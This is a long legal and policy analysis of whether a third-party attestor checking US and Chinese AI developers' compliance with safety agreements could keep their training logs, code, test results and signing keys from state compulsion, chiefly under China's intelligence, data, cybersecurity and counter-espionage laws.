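# Can an attestor under US or Chinese law keep rival AI developers' secrets from the state?

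## What would an attestor hold, and what exactly would it be promising?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI systems. Some of them may make safety commitments to each other, such as testing a model before releasing it or staying below a limit on the size of the models they train. Each would want to know whether the other was complying, but neither would want to open its files to a competitor. One solution is an attestor, a third party that inspects both developers' confidential material and tells each only whether the other complied.

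Compulsion laws in China and the US put the confidentiality of this arrangement in doubt. Under these laws, the state can order a person or organisation to hand over information or give help, and often bans them from revealing the order. A developer that shows its records to an attestor therefore has to consider who else could get them from the attestor.

The attestor is still a proposal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access to their AI systems, and that independent auditors could serve as intermediaries both sides trust. They acknowledge that direct access is conceivable, since arms-control treaties have let rivals inspect each other's missile sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow for either a government body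 or a third party as the inspector and leave open which organisation should do the job.

### A training limit and the five things needed to check it

Suppose a US developer, U, and a Chinese developer, C, agree not to use more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations to train any one model, because computation is a rough proxy for how dangerous the model might be. An attestor, A, checks whether both comply.

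Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how such a check could work. Each developer keeps a register of what its AI chips were doing, the inspector confirms that the register is accurate, and the developer then shows that too few chip-hours are left over to hide a forbidden run. If *H* is the number of unexplained chip-hours, *r* the most operations a chip can perform in an hour and *L* the limit, A wants to see that *H* × *r* < *L*. Suppose C owns 100,000 chips and A looks at 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. A confirms what the chips did for 200 million of them. If a chip can manage at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the other 16 million chip-hours allow about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under a limit of 10²⁶. (The numbers are invented, and a real check would also have to rule out undeclared chips and runs spread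 over several periods.)

The arithmetic is easy. Confirming the 200 million chip-hours is hard, and it is the reason A ends up holding sensitive things.

The attestor needs training logs to see which chips each run used, for how long and with what results. A rival would learn from these logs which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and a state would learn how fast a foreign developer is moving and how much computing power it has. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of how chips were used as far more sensitive than declarations of who owns them, because usage declarations contain a developer's core secrets.

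The attestor needs samples of code because a developer could invent its logs. One remedy that Baker and colleagues discuss is to re-run randomly chosen segments of the training and check whether the results roughly match those claimed, which requires the real training code and data. Code is small and easy to copy. Under a compute limit it may be the most valuable thing A has, since a more efficient training method produces a better model from the same permitted number of operations.

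A would hold the results of dangerous-capability tests, because the limit is only a proxy for dangerous capability. U and C would reasonably ask A to test whether models near the limit can, say, write working attack software or help someone make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also test versions without safety guardrails, to see the worst case. An intelligence service that obtained the results would learn what a foreign model can do and where its safeguards fail. In a field like biology, even the test questions and answer keys can be hazardous.

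The fourth item is correspondence with staff. Logs can be false in ways that only an employee would notice, so Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspector, with enough routine visitors that the employer can't tell who reported something. A's notes from these visits would show who did. The employer would want to know that, as would a government that wanted to punish the person or a foreign government that wanted to recruit them.

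Last, A holds the private key with which it signs its findings. A publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a finding was signed with the private one. Whoever obtains the private key can issue a finding that "C complied" which U cannot tell from a real one. Scher and Thiergart describe the same weakness in chips that report their own location, since someone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. So a state might want A's key even if it had no interest in anybody's secrets, because it could use the key to falsely clear its own developer or falsely accuse the foreign one.

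The list leaves out the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Baker and colleagues would have developers declare those too, through technology that protects them. The example assumes that the weights stay on the developers' own machines and that A works on them there, which makes it an easier case than some real schemes.

A probably could not manage with less between rivals, because it usually has to see more to convince a suspicious rival. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. In the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks testing a system from outside and takes the company's statements largely at face value. In the second, the auditor spends months examining samples of logs, internal documents and interviews, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. They think a very sceptical party would not rely even on the third level when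 the stakes are very high. For checking US-Chinese cooperation on safety, they suggest the fourth, which includes short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records. In January 2026 they judged that the fourth level was not yet feasible and would be possible by late 2027 at the earliest.

An arms inspection can expose more than the weapons it is meant to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. They are fairly relaxed about inspectors who walk through a data centre and count machines, but worry more about people who read code and data, since such people may remember or pass on more than the verdict requires. A therefore also holds whatever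 its staff remember, and a state can question them about it.

### Why a contract gives way to an order

Brundage and colleagues propose sensible safeguards for auditors. The legal ones are nondisclosure agreements, liability for breach of contract, and professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle information. Auditors might also use monitored devices, work on the company's premises, or split the job so that no one sees everything. "Clean teams", a practice from company mergers, restrict confidential material to people who take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues name leaks, theft and sabotage as the dangers.

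The legal safeguards do very little against a lawful order from a state. A nondisclosure agreement does not bind the state, which has not signed it. Courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to break the law, and commercial agreements usually explicitly allow disclosure that the law requires. A faces fines or worse if it refuses the order. If it obeys, U may sue, but A can usually answer that it had no lawful choice, and damages would not get the logs back. If another country's law forbids the disclosure, A may have a real ground for refusing, but that ground comes from that law and not from A's contract with U.

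U and C can still use a contract to require A to delete material on a schedule, contest doubtful orders in court and notify them of orders wherever the law allows. The deletion has to happen before an order arrives, because destroying files afterwards is commonly a crime.

### Four promises that sound alike

When A tells C "your material is confidential", it could mean any of four things.

| A's promise | What would have to be true | Could U or C see a breach? |
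|---|---|---|
| A will not disclose voluntarily | A's staff are loyal and penalties for leaking are serious | Sometimes, if the material turns up elsewhere |
| A cannot be forced to disclose | No state with power over A has a law that reaches the material | Rarely: the statutes are public, but their use may be secret |
| A will tell the developers if a state forces it | No law or order forbids A to speak | No: silence looks the same either way |
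| A holds nothing worth forcing out | A's files contain nothing useful to a rival or a state | Partly, by inspecting A's systems beforehand |

An honest attestor can guarantee that it will not disclose voluntarily, and contracts and professional sanctions support that promise well. But A could keep that promise and still be forced to hand over everything it has. Legislatures and courts decide whether anyone can force A to disclose. The promise to give notice fails whenever a demand comes with a nondisclosure order, which forbids the recipient to reveal the demand. The claim to hold nothing worth taking depends on engineering, and it is false in the example because A holds five things worth taking.

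C cannot watch what A does when an official calls. Harack and colleagues borrow a point from game theory: cooperation between wary parties lasts when each can detect the other's cheating and expects to deal with it again. They also use the idea of a "covert adversary", an actor that follows the rules only where it might get caught breaking them. A crude version of this reasoning applies to A. Let *V* be what A would lose if the developers found out it had disclosed their material, *p* the chance that they find out, and *c* the cost of refusing an order. An attestor that considers only its own interest refuses when *p* × *V* > *c*. If A's future business is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected loss from obeying is $1 million, so A would hand the files over if the penalty for refusing were any larger. Compulsion laws raise *c* through penalties and push *p* towards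 zero through secrecy.

A's staff may have principles and refuse a state's order even if they would suffer badly for it. But C can't verify that in advance, and would be unwise to rely on it to protect its training code. Nor can A easily prove afterwards that nothing happened. Harack and colleagues stress that it is much harder to show that something does not exist than to show that it does, and "no state has ever ordered us to disclose" is a claim that something does not exist. So C has to judge A's promise by what it can see beforehand: what the laws allow, how states have used them, who has power over A, and what A's systems keep.

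### How a state gets power over an attestor

A state can compel A to hand over its files, but it can also steal them by breaking into A's computers, or infiltrate A by planting or bribing an employee. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. An official can also apply pressure informally, such as by mentioning a visa or a licence renewal, without issuing a written order that anyone could challenge in court. Each method requires different defences. Encryption may stop a thief, but it doesn't help much if A has the key and a court orders A to use it. Vetting catches some infiltrators, but it doesn't prevent an employee from obeying a valid order.

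A adds risk only to the extent that it makes secrets easier to obtain than they already are through these other routes. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection gives away none of a state's secrets if foreign intelligence services have already learned everything it would reveal. Similarly, if China's intelligence services could take U's training logs from U directly, an order to A would add little.

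Compulsion, unlike theft, requires jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the body concerned. A state can get it in several ways, and one is often enough:

- Territory: A has an office, a server or a visiting inspector in the country. Harack and colleagues warn that a state leaving an agreement might seize whatever sits on its soil.
- Incorporation: A exists as a legal entity under that state's law, so the state can give orders to its directors.
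- Staff: A's employees are citizens or residents, whom the state can order personally or punish at home.
- Property: A keeps money or buildings where the state can freeze or seize them.
- Business: A sells services in the country and would lose that market if it refused.
- Suppliers: a company that hosts A's files or carries its email is within the state's power, even if A is not.

How far each of these stretches depends on the particular law, but they are hard to avoid. Suppose A is a Swiss foundation that stores its files with a US cloud company, employs two Chinese engineers and inspects data centres in both countries. The US could seek the files from the cloud company, and China could seek information from the engineers or stop an inspector during a visit to C. The on-site work that Brundage and colleagues recommend for security makes this worse in one respect, because it puts A's people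 inside the country whose developer they are inspecting.

The attestor would also expose one developer more than the other. The US government can already give orders to U, so a US attestor adds little to U's risk at home, but it may put C's logs, code and staff correspondence within the US government's reach for the first time. A Chinese attestor would likewise expose U more than C. An order to a supplier is the hardest for either developer to guard against, because the supplier may be able to hand over A's files without A learning of it.

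## What does China's National Intelligence Law oblige an organisation to do?

An attestor with a parent, an office or employees in China would have to consider the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended in April 2018. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, describes it as the first public regulation of the country's intelligence services. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, it codifies existing practice and adds some significant new principles. Foreign critics usually quote only one very broad sentence, in Article 7, but other articles would do more to help an intelligence officer obtain the attestor's files.

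### The duty to help and the power to take

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). Anyone who learns secrets of that work must keep them, and the state undertakes to protect those who help.

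Article 7 names no official or procedure. Article 14 comes closer to an order, because it lets an intelligence agency that is lawfully doing its work require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from any relevant department, organisation or citizen. This wording is from the translation on China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, which lists the amended version. The agencies are the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence. Article 14 does not mention a judge or set a form for the demand, a deadline, or a limit on how much an agency can ask for.

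Article 16 allows officers who have approval and the right papers to enter restricted premises, question organisations and individuals, and examine or take away relevant files, materials and objects. Article 17 lets them use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment, provided that they return what they took and pay for its use and any damage. Tanner points out that earlier statutes, especially the Counterespionage Law of 2014, already gave officers similar powers.

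Suppose A keeps U's training logs on an encrypted disk in Beijing. Officers could take the disk under Article 16 and then use Article 14 to require an engineer to decrypt it. If A's signing key is on a device that officers can pick up and use, they might not need the engineer's help to get the key.

Article 10 allows the intelligence agencies to use the necessary methods in China and abroad, but it puts no duty on anyone else. Article 11 requires them to collect information about acts that endanger China's national security and interests, if a foreign organisation or person carries out, instigates or funds those acts, or colludes in them with someone in China.

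Several articles restrain the agencies. Article 8 requires them to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or to leak trade secrets and personal information, and Article 31 makes such conduct punishable. These rules offer U some reassurance about indiscreet officers, but the ban on leaking trade secrets implies that the agencies will hold some. It is also unclear from the text whether giving U's code to a Chinese ministry or laboratory would count as a leak.

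Article 27 gives any individual or organisation the right to report officers who abuse their powers. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result, and nobody may retaliate. Tanner suspects that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. He also finds no procedure for suspending a demand while a complaint is pending, so A could win its complaint months after the officers had copied everything.

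Articles 28 and 29 set out the penalties. If someone breaks the law by obstructing intelligence work, the intelligence agency can recommend that their employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police can issue a warning or detain them for up to 15 days. They are prosecuted if the conduct amounts to a crime. The same penalties apply to anyone who leaks state secrets connected with intelligence work. Neither article sets a fine for an organisation.

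Because of Article 29, the developers could not rely much on a promise by A to tell them about demands. A would have no safe way to judge whether a demand was itself a state secret, and an employee who guessed wrong could go to jail. *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign enterprises by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, lists the National Intelligence Law among the statutes that play a key role in keeping intelligence work confidential.

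### Does Article 7 require anyone to spy?

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, reads the 2017 law as a move from defence to offence. It obliges organisations to help with China's own intelligence gathering, whereas the Counterespionage Law obliged them to prevent and stop spying against China. The 2017 law does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work", but Article 2 ties that work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which covers the economy, technology and culture as well as military matters. Tanner contrasts this with Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on US intelligence activities, which defines its terms at length and prohibits certain practices.

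Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale Law School who runs the translation site China Law Translate, argues that this overstates Article 7. He reads the article as having no enforcement mechanism of its own. The law punishes people for obstructing intelligence work, which is different from declining to help with it. He also thinks that the phrase "according to law" and Article 11's list of what the agencies collect limit the duty.

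The text partly supports Daum on enforcement. Article 28 penalises a person who violates the law and obstructs an agency, so it does not punish an institute merely for never volunteering anything to the security services. But A would probably face a direct demand. If an officer with the proper papers asks for a disk and A's director locks the room, the director has stopped the officer from using a power that Article 16 grants, and it is hard to see how that would not be obstruction.

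It's less clear what happens if the officer already has the disk and the engineer simply refuses to decrypt it. Tanner notes that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a failure to assist. On Daum's reading, the engineer should be safe. But the state security organs and the police can each make the demand and order the detention, so the engineer would be relying on the agency to read its own powers as narrowly as Daum does.

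The phrase "according to law" protects A less than it seems to. Even if it means that A must help only where a legal provision requires it, an officer can cite Article 14, Article 16, or provisions in China's data, cybersecurity and counter-espionage laws. The phrase would still exclude demands from an official with no authority and demands made for private gain, though Article 19 already forbids the latter.

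Article 11 suggests another limit. If the duty to help covers only the information described there, U's training methods look safe, since a US company that trains a model in the United States for commercial reasons is not obviously endangering China. This reading has two problems. First, Article 11 requires the agencies to collect this information but does not restrict them to it, and Article 2 gives intelligence work the much wider purpose of informing major national decisions. Second, and only for an attestor, the files themselves may fall under Article 11. If A's files suggest that U secretly trained a model far above the agreed limit, a Chinese agency could plausibly call that a foreign act endangering national security, and Article 11 would then cover the evidence.

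So Daum seems right that Article 7 alone does not force every Chinese organisation to spy under threat of punishment. That is little comfort to A, because Articles 14 and 16 would apply to it whatever Article 7 means. Tanner makes the stronger claim that the law creates duties to assist with offensive espionage, a reading the wording permits but does not require.

### The argument over Huawei

The fullest argument about the law concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, because foreign governments were deciding whether to let it build their mobile networks. Hoffman and Kania (2018), in *Huawei and the ambiguity of China’s intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, quote Huawei's position that Chinese law gives the government no authority to make telecoms firms install backdoors (hidden routes into equipment). In May 2018 two Zhong Lun lawyers submitted a 37-page opinion supporting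 this position to the US telecoms regulator.

Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, asked other lawyers about the opinion's main claims. Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law mentions backdoors, which is true, and that the National Intelligence Law does not compel "malicious activities". Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument disingenuous because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, thought Huawei could not refuse. Other lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China.

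That last point bears most directly on A, because A mostly holds files. An order to hand over existing files counts as "assistance" with hardly any interpretation, while an order to sabotage one's own products counts only if the word is read broadly. Zhong Lun's argument about backdoors might help A resist an order to sign a false finding, since that would also deceive a client, but it wouldn't help A withhold the logs.

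Zhong Lun also relied on safeguards, arguing that agents may not make companies act against their legitimate interests and can demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals. Yang's reporting gives reasons to doubt these safeguards. The authorities have interpreted national security widely enough to investigate staff of non-governmental organisations and Chinese nationals working for foreign media, and there was no public example of a company refusing a demand for data except by leaving China.

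Zhong Lun replied that such cases are rare, so a lack of precedents is normal. The absence of known refusals is indeed weak evidence, because it could mean either that companies always gave in or that the agencies seldom asked. The secrecy duty would hide either pattern.

Huawei sought other support. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion and called it a sound analysis, but explained that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* adds that the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies, and that Zhong Lun's managing partner is also a deputy Communist Party secretary. The disclaimer is more damaging because it leaves Clifford Chance's endorsement with little independent weight. A Party post might bias a lawyer, but it doesn't make an argument wrong. Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University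 of Pennsylvania, submitted a separate statement. In a post reproduced in *Huawei: Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call* (2019), an opponent, Donald Clarke of George Washington University, described the statement as largely supporting Huawei.

Clarke's main objection is that the opinion answers the wrong question. He regards China as a Leninist state that recognises no limits on government power, and he points out that officials can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecuting it. Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, quotes him calling Chinese courts "an arm of the state" rather than a check on it. If he is right, the outcome will be the same whether A wins or loses the legal argument about Article 14.

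Huawei commissioned a rebuttal that called Clarke's view misguided and unsupported by evidence. It cited the Administrative Procedure Law, which lets companies sue government bodies, and a public court directory with millions of cases in which firms had challenged official acts. These cases are evidence that Chinese law sometimes restrains officials, but a dispute over a permit or a fine is a poor guide to how a secret demand from state security would be handled. Reynolds reports no example of a company suing over such a demand, and a partner at a Chinese firm, speaking anonymously to Yang, said that China had no path for such a lawsuit. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) records that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law conceded his view was purely legal and left political realities aside.

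The Chinese government acknowledges the duty. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said in March 2019 that organisations and citizens must assist national intelligence work, but that China asks companies to "strictly abide by local laws" when abroad. Premier Li Keqiang said that the government had not asked Chinese companies to spy on other countries and never would. A Chinese company abroad could cite these statements to an official who asked it to break local law. But they are not legislation, and they do not help with material held inside China, where the local law is the National Intelligence Law.

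Clarke's and Daum's views are compatible, since the statute may require less than its critics think and the state can still get more than the statute requires. Carlsson comes close to holding both views. She thinks that refusing is difficult more because of basic power relations and custom than because of any law, and that the 2017 law therefore changed little in practice for Chinese citizens.

This suggests that, for an attestor, the penalties in the statute matter less than the other consequences of refusing. An institute would be more likely to find a director willing to serve 15 days of detention than one willing to risk the institute's licence, its funding and their own career. Clarke's argument is also somewhat reassuring, because if China's leverage comes from its power over people and property, a broadly worded law gives it little extra leverage over a body with no people or property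 there.

### Whom the law covers

Article 7 contains no territorial limit. In *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling contrasts it with China's Cyber Security Law, which expressly applies within Chinese territory, and infers that the legislature may have left out a limit in order to claim jurisdiction abroad. Newer laws could support the opposite inference, that the legislature would have mentioned conduct abroad if it had meant to cover it. The Ethnic Unity and Progress Law of 2026, for example, extends to organisations and individuals outside China, including non-Chinese ones (China Kennisnetwerk, 2026). Because Chinese legislators have written both kinds of provision, the absence of either from the 2017 law is little evidence of whether Article 7 applies abroad.

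Mannheimer Swartling's report is a standard source on the law's coverage. The firm says it read an English translation literally, interpreted it through public international law and did not try to determine its meaning within the Chinese legal system. Carlsson reached much the same conclusions in 2025, but she links to the firm's report, so the two are not fully independent.

The drafting history can also be read in two ways. The May 2017 draft listed state organs, armed forces, parties, social organisations, enterprises, public institutions and citizens. The final text lists only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law by removing enterprises, although he doubts that businesses gained much from the change. Mannheimer Swartling and Carlsson think the drafters replaced the list with a catch-all term. The catch-all reading seems more likely, since a company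 is an organisation in any ordinary sense, and none of the Zhong Lun claims that Yang reports depends on Huawei not being an organisation.

Both accounts agree on the main groups:

- The law covers every organisation established in China, including the Chinese subsidiary of a foreign company. It does not cover the foreign parent, and the subsidiary normally has no power to give its parent orders.
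- It covers Chinese citizens wherever they live, since citizenship does not depend on residence and international law generally lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad.
- It may cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent, which is the most disputed case.

Mannheimer Swartling describes three ways for China to reach such a subsidiary. Officials could claim that the law applies to the whole corporate group, or they could approach Chinese citizens who work at the subsidiary. They could also tell the parent to use its ordinary powers as owner, for example by instructing the subsidiary to cooperate or by replacing its managers with people who will. Zhong Lun denied that the law has territorial jurisdiction over Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. That denial addresses the claims over the group and its employees, but not the parent's powers as owner. Clarke told Reynolds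 that a Chinese parent must obey the authorities and that a wholly owned subsidiary must obey its parent.

US commentators often go further than this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, told the telecoms regulator that the law requires Chinese firms to cooperate wherever they are physically located. That reading is possible for firms that a Chinese parent controls, but FDD presents it as settled, while Mannheimer Swartling calls it conceivable.

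China may also be unable to enforce a law abroad even when it applies there. Chinese police cannot lawfully detain an engineer in Geneva, but they can wait for the engineer to come home. Carlsson notes that the state may also be able to pressure people abroad through relatives or property in China. She adds that this makes citizenship less important in practice, because officials can pressure a foreigner in the same way. Giving up Chinese citizenship may not help either. China does not recognise dual nationality, and its authorities insist that Gui Minhai, a bookseller with Swedish citizenship, has resumed his Chinese citizenship.

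### Three versions of the attestor

Suppose first that A is a Chinese institute with its offices and servers in Beijing. Every article discussed above applies to it. An agency could require A's help, send officers to examine its files and forbid its staff to tell U. The duty in Article 7 has no exception for independent bodies, researchers or auditors, so a charter calling the institute independent would not exempt it. Moving the servers to Singapore would not change much, because A's managers in Beijing could still order their colleagues to send the files back. Nearly all of the added risk would fall on U, as with any Chinese attestor.

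Suppose that A is a Swiss foundation with a small office in Beijing for inspecting C. The law covers the office but, on Mannheimer Swartling's reading, not the headquarters. If the office holds only C's material, ordering it to hand that material over would give China little that it could not get from C. If the office's staff can log in to a shared system that also contains U's files, an officer could tell them to open those files and call it assistance under Article 14. The text does not make clear whether Article 14 allows this, and A's employee would have to dispute it with the officer in person.

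The foundation could reduce this risk by keeping U's files off any system that the Beijing office can use, but its people could still be questioned. Articles 7 and 14 impose duties on citizens, but Tanner notes that Article 16 lets officers question any individual, and the law does not expressly give anyone the right to refuse to answer. A Swiss inspector who read U's code last month and is visiting C this month could face questions about both. Local employees are more exposed. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warns that China's national security laws may compel Chinese nationals whom US firms employ in China to assist Chinese intelligence efforts, and the same reasoning would apply to a Swiss employer.

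Last, suppose the foundation has no office in China but employs two Chinese engineers in Geneva. The law does not cover the foundation, but on its wording it does cover the engineers, who would have to help the Chinese state and keep that help secret. Complying might break Swiss law, a risk Mannheimer Swartling warns of in such cases generally, and the engineers could reasonably refuse. A could not tell whether they had complied.

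A would do better to limit how much of U's material any single employee can see or copy, whatever their nationality, than to employ no Chinese citizens. Excluding Chinese citizens would penalise people for their nationality, might be illegal, and would give C good reason to distrust A. It would also leave the gap that Carlsson identifies, since a Swiss engineer with a parent in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese engineer whose family has emigrated.

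## What do China's data, cybersecurity and counter-espionage laws add?

The Data Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Counterespionage Law overlap with the National Intelligence Law, but between them they specify who approves a demand, what officers can take and the penalties for refusal. The National Intelligence Law sets no form for a demand and no fine for an organisation that refuses one. A Chinese official who wanted A's files could therefore probably rely on the other three laws instead. That would leave less room to dispute the demand, and A could better predict what would happen if it refused.

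### An order for data

Article 35 of the Data Security Law applies when the police or state security organs need data to safeguard national security or investigate crimes. According to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation from a Stanford University project, officers must go through "strict approval procedures", and the organisations and individuals concerned must cooperate. Article 35 does not specify who gives the approval or mention a court. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so an inspector's paper notebook counts as well as files on a server.

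Under Article 48, an organisation that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $74,000), and the managers responsible face 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each (up to about $15,000). These sums are small for an attestor that depends on its reputation. In the earlier example, A expected to lose $1 million by obeying, so even a purely selfish attestor would refuse if the fines were the only penalty.

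Article 35 applies to all of A's files, however sensitive they are. The files may also be "important data", which brings extra duties. Article 21 requires regions, government departments and industries to draw up catalogues of important data, based on the harm a leak or misuse could do. It also creates a stricter category of "core" data, which includes data related to national security and the lifelines of the economy.

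Whether AI training records qualify as important data depends on the catalogues, which can be open-ended. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) sets out the car industry's definition, which includes traffic near military zones, data from charging networks, and any other data that the authorities decide may affect national security or the public interest. CNA (2023), a US defence research organisation, notes that important data can include patents and trade secrets. A similar definition for AI could easily cover the logs of C's largest training runs.

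If A held important data in China, Article 30 would require it to send regulators periodic risk assessments stating what types of important data it held, how much, and what it did with them. The state would therefore know what kinds of secrets A held before demanding any of them. A would also need a security assessment by the cyberspace regulator to take C's logs out of the country. Article 24 lets the state review any data handling that may affect national security, which could include the whole inspection arrangement, and A could not appeal the decision.

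Article 38 requires state bodies to collect data only within the scope of their legal duties and to keep commercial secrets confidential. This protects U no better than the similar rule in the National Intelligence Law.

### Help with reading it

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The duty to help the authorities is now in Article 30, though older commentary calls it Article 28. It requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The law firm Garrigues explains that anyone who owns or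 manages a network is a network operator, so A would probably qualify just by running an office network in Beijing.

An agency could get A's files under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, then use this duty under the Cybersecurity Law to make A's engineers decrypt or explain them. According to CNA, China's security laws can justify access to encryption keys.

ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a US intelligence notice for companies, goes further and describes the Cybersecurity Law as requiring that data stored in China be accessible to the intelligence services. But Article 30 only requires help with a particular lawful activity. It doesn't give agencies a permanent connection to everyone's servers, so A would at least know that an agency had asked.

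Article 23 requires network operators to keep logs of their network's activity for at least six months, which limits A's ability to protect people by deleting records. These logs, which are separate from U's training logs, might show which of C's employees had contacted A, and when.

The amendment's article on AI, Article 20, adds little for an attestor. It commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. It gives officials no new power to inspect models, although regulators could cite it when they write more detailed rules. The amendment also widened the liability of organisations abroad. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Article 77 used to cover only foreign activity that endangered critical infrastructure, and now covers any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity.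 A Swiss attestor that received files from a willing developer would have a good argument that it had not endangered China's cybersecurity, and Article 77 does not oblige it to help anyone.

### How an inspection could look like espionage

The Counterespionage Law is more dangerous for A because it could make A itself the suspect. Before the 2023 revision, the rule on obtaining secrets covered state secrets and intelligence. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) adds any other "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", and the law does not define those interests. A foreign organisation commits espionage if it steals, spies out, illegally buys or illegally provides such material, even if it is not a spy agency, and so does a Chinese organisation that colludes with it in doing so.

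Suppose A is a Swiss foundation that visits C's data centre and takes away a copy of its chip-usage logs. A is a foreign organisation, and the logs show how much computing power a leading Chinese developer has, so an official could easily connect them with national interests. The case would depend on whether someone had obtained or provided the logs illegally. C's consent is a good defence against an accusation of theft, but it does not help if C needed a security assessment to export the logs and never got one, or if the logs contained a state secret.

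Licensing rules could also make an attestor's work illegal. Zhong Lun's guide for foreign enterprises warns that only licensed institutions may carry out market or social investigations for foreign clients, and that social investigations also need official approval. Checking chip logs doesn't obviously fall into either category, but interviewing C's employees on behalf of a US competitor might.

The staff visits that Baker and colleagues propose would be the hardest part of the inspection to defend. C's agreement to the inspection might not cover an employee who privately told a foreign body that C's logs were false. To a state security officer, such a conversation would look a lot like recruiting a source.

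A's funding also affects the legal risk to C's employees. Zhong Lun explains that an "agent" of a spy organisation is anyone the organisation or its members instruct, commission or fund to endanger China's security, and that the central state security authority decides who qualifies. If a US intelligence agency paid for A's work, an employee of C who accepted a task from A could face a Criminal Law charge punishable by ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in minor cases.

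Officials can also decide, after material has left China, that it was sensitive. Zhong Lun describes a former manager of an agricultural company who sold abroad the parent seeds of five types of rice. The secrecy authorities classified the seeds as intelligence, and in January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced him to 18 months in prison. State security punished 17 other people. By the state's account he had colluded with a foreign spy agency, so his case is a poor parallel for an inspection that both developers had openly agreed to. But officials who can classify rice seeds as intelligence could also classify training logs that way.

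A's best protection would be to get written approval from the Chinese government before the inspection, explicitly covering the exports and the interviews. That would make it hard to argue that C had provided the material illegally. But the government could attach conditions, and might well ask for the names of the people A interviewed.

### What state security can do to A

State security can use some of its powers without suspecting A of anything. During any counter-espionage assignment, Article 25 lets officers examine electronic equipment and programs, and Article 26 lets them read and take relevant documents and data. The holder must cooperate with requests under Article 26. The head of a state security organ at city level or above must approve the use of either power. Once officers are investigating espionage, they can also search premises and seize property that they suspect was used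 for it. Article 32 requires the people and organisations concerned to provide information truthfully, and they "may not refuse". Under Article 33, a provincial state security organ can have a suspect stopped from leaving China, and that suspect could be a Swiss inspector on a two-week visit.

Officers using these powers must follow more procedure than the National Intelligence Law requires. At least two officers must attend and show their credentials, and they must record important searches and seizures on video. Zhong Lun says that separate enforcement rules require officers who take data to issue a written notice, which the holder signs, and that suspects may decline to answer irrelevant questions. If a notice covered only C's files, A could cite it when the officers opened U's. Article 11 also allows officers to use what they obtain only for counter-espionage work, so passing U's code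 to a Chinese laboratory would clearly break the law.

These safeguards would work better if someone outside the agency enforced them. The official who approves the demand works for the agency that wants the data, and U would probably never hear of a breach. A might not be able to show U the written notice, since Article 8 requires everyone to keep the secrets of counter-espionage work. Article 60 of the law, in the National People's Congress's English version, allows up to ten days' detention for disclosing state secrets about that work, even where the disclosure is not a crime.

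Refusal carries heavier penalties under the Counter-Espionage Law than under the Data Security Law alone. Article 59 imports the Data Security Law's fines for refusing access to data. Article 60 adds detention of up to ten days and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan for intentionally obstructing officers. Article 54 lets state security advise regulators to suspend the business of an organisation that has broken the law, or to revoke its licences or registration. Losing its registration would cost A far more than the $1 million it expected to lose by obeying, so a selfish attestor that would have paid the fine under the Data Security Law alone would now hand over the files.

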